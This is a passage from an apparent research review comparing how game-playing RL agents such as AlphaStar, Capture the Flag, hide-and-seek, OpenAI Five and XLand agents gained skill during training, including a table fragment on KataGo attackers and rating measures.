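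| ROA-Star | One reported for each version | Buildings chosen against test opponents | Elo over the first ten days |
| KataGo | Several attackers | Shapes used in the attacks | Attackers' win rates |
| *RL Grokking Recipe* | Several models and tasks | None comparable | Full-pass rate throughout training |

The training record of the Capture the Flag agents is the closest match to AlphaStar's. In both, strategies came and went while the rating of the strongest agents rose steadily. The Capture the Flag record is better evidence in one respect, because it tracks what agents did, while AlphaStar's tracks only what they built. Neither project published its largest short-term rating gain, so small jumps can't be ruled out in either.

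Hide-and-seek shows abrupt changes in particular tactics most clearly, and three runs make it unlikely that the sequence was a fluke. But it is a much simpler game than StarCraft II or Dota 2, and a few objects can change who wins. A new use for a ramp affects nearly every game of hide-and-seek, while a new tactic in Dota 2 may matter only in some match-ups or for a few minutes. The same kind of discovery could therefore have a much smaller effect on OpenAI Five's rating.

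The coding experiments also tested narrow abilities, because each model practised one family of problems. Their sudden gains are more like the XLand agents' rapid improvement on a single task after extra training than the agents' progress across the whole test set.

DeepMind's main agents changed their mix of units gradually, but the main agent in Tencent's small copy of the AlphaStar league soon gave up most of its variety. The difference could come from the amount of computation, the use of a single race or the weaker imitation-trained network. Han and colleagues changed all three at once, so their repeats can't show which one mattered most.
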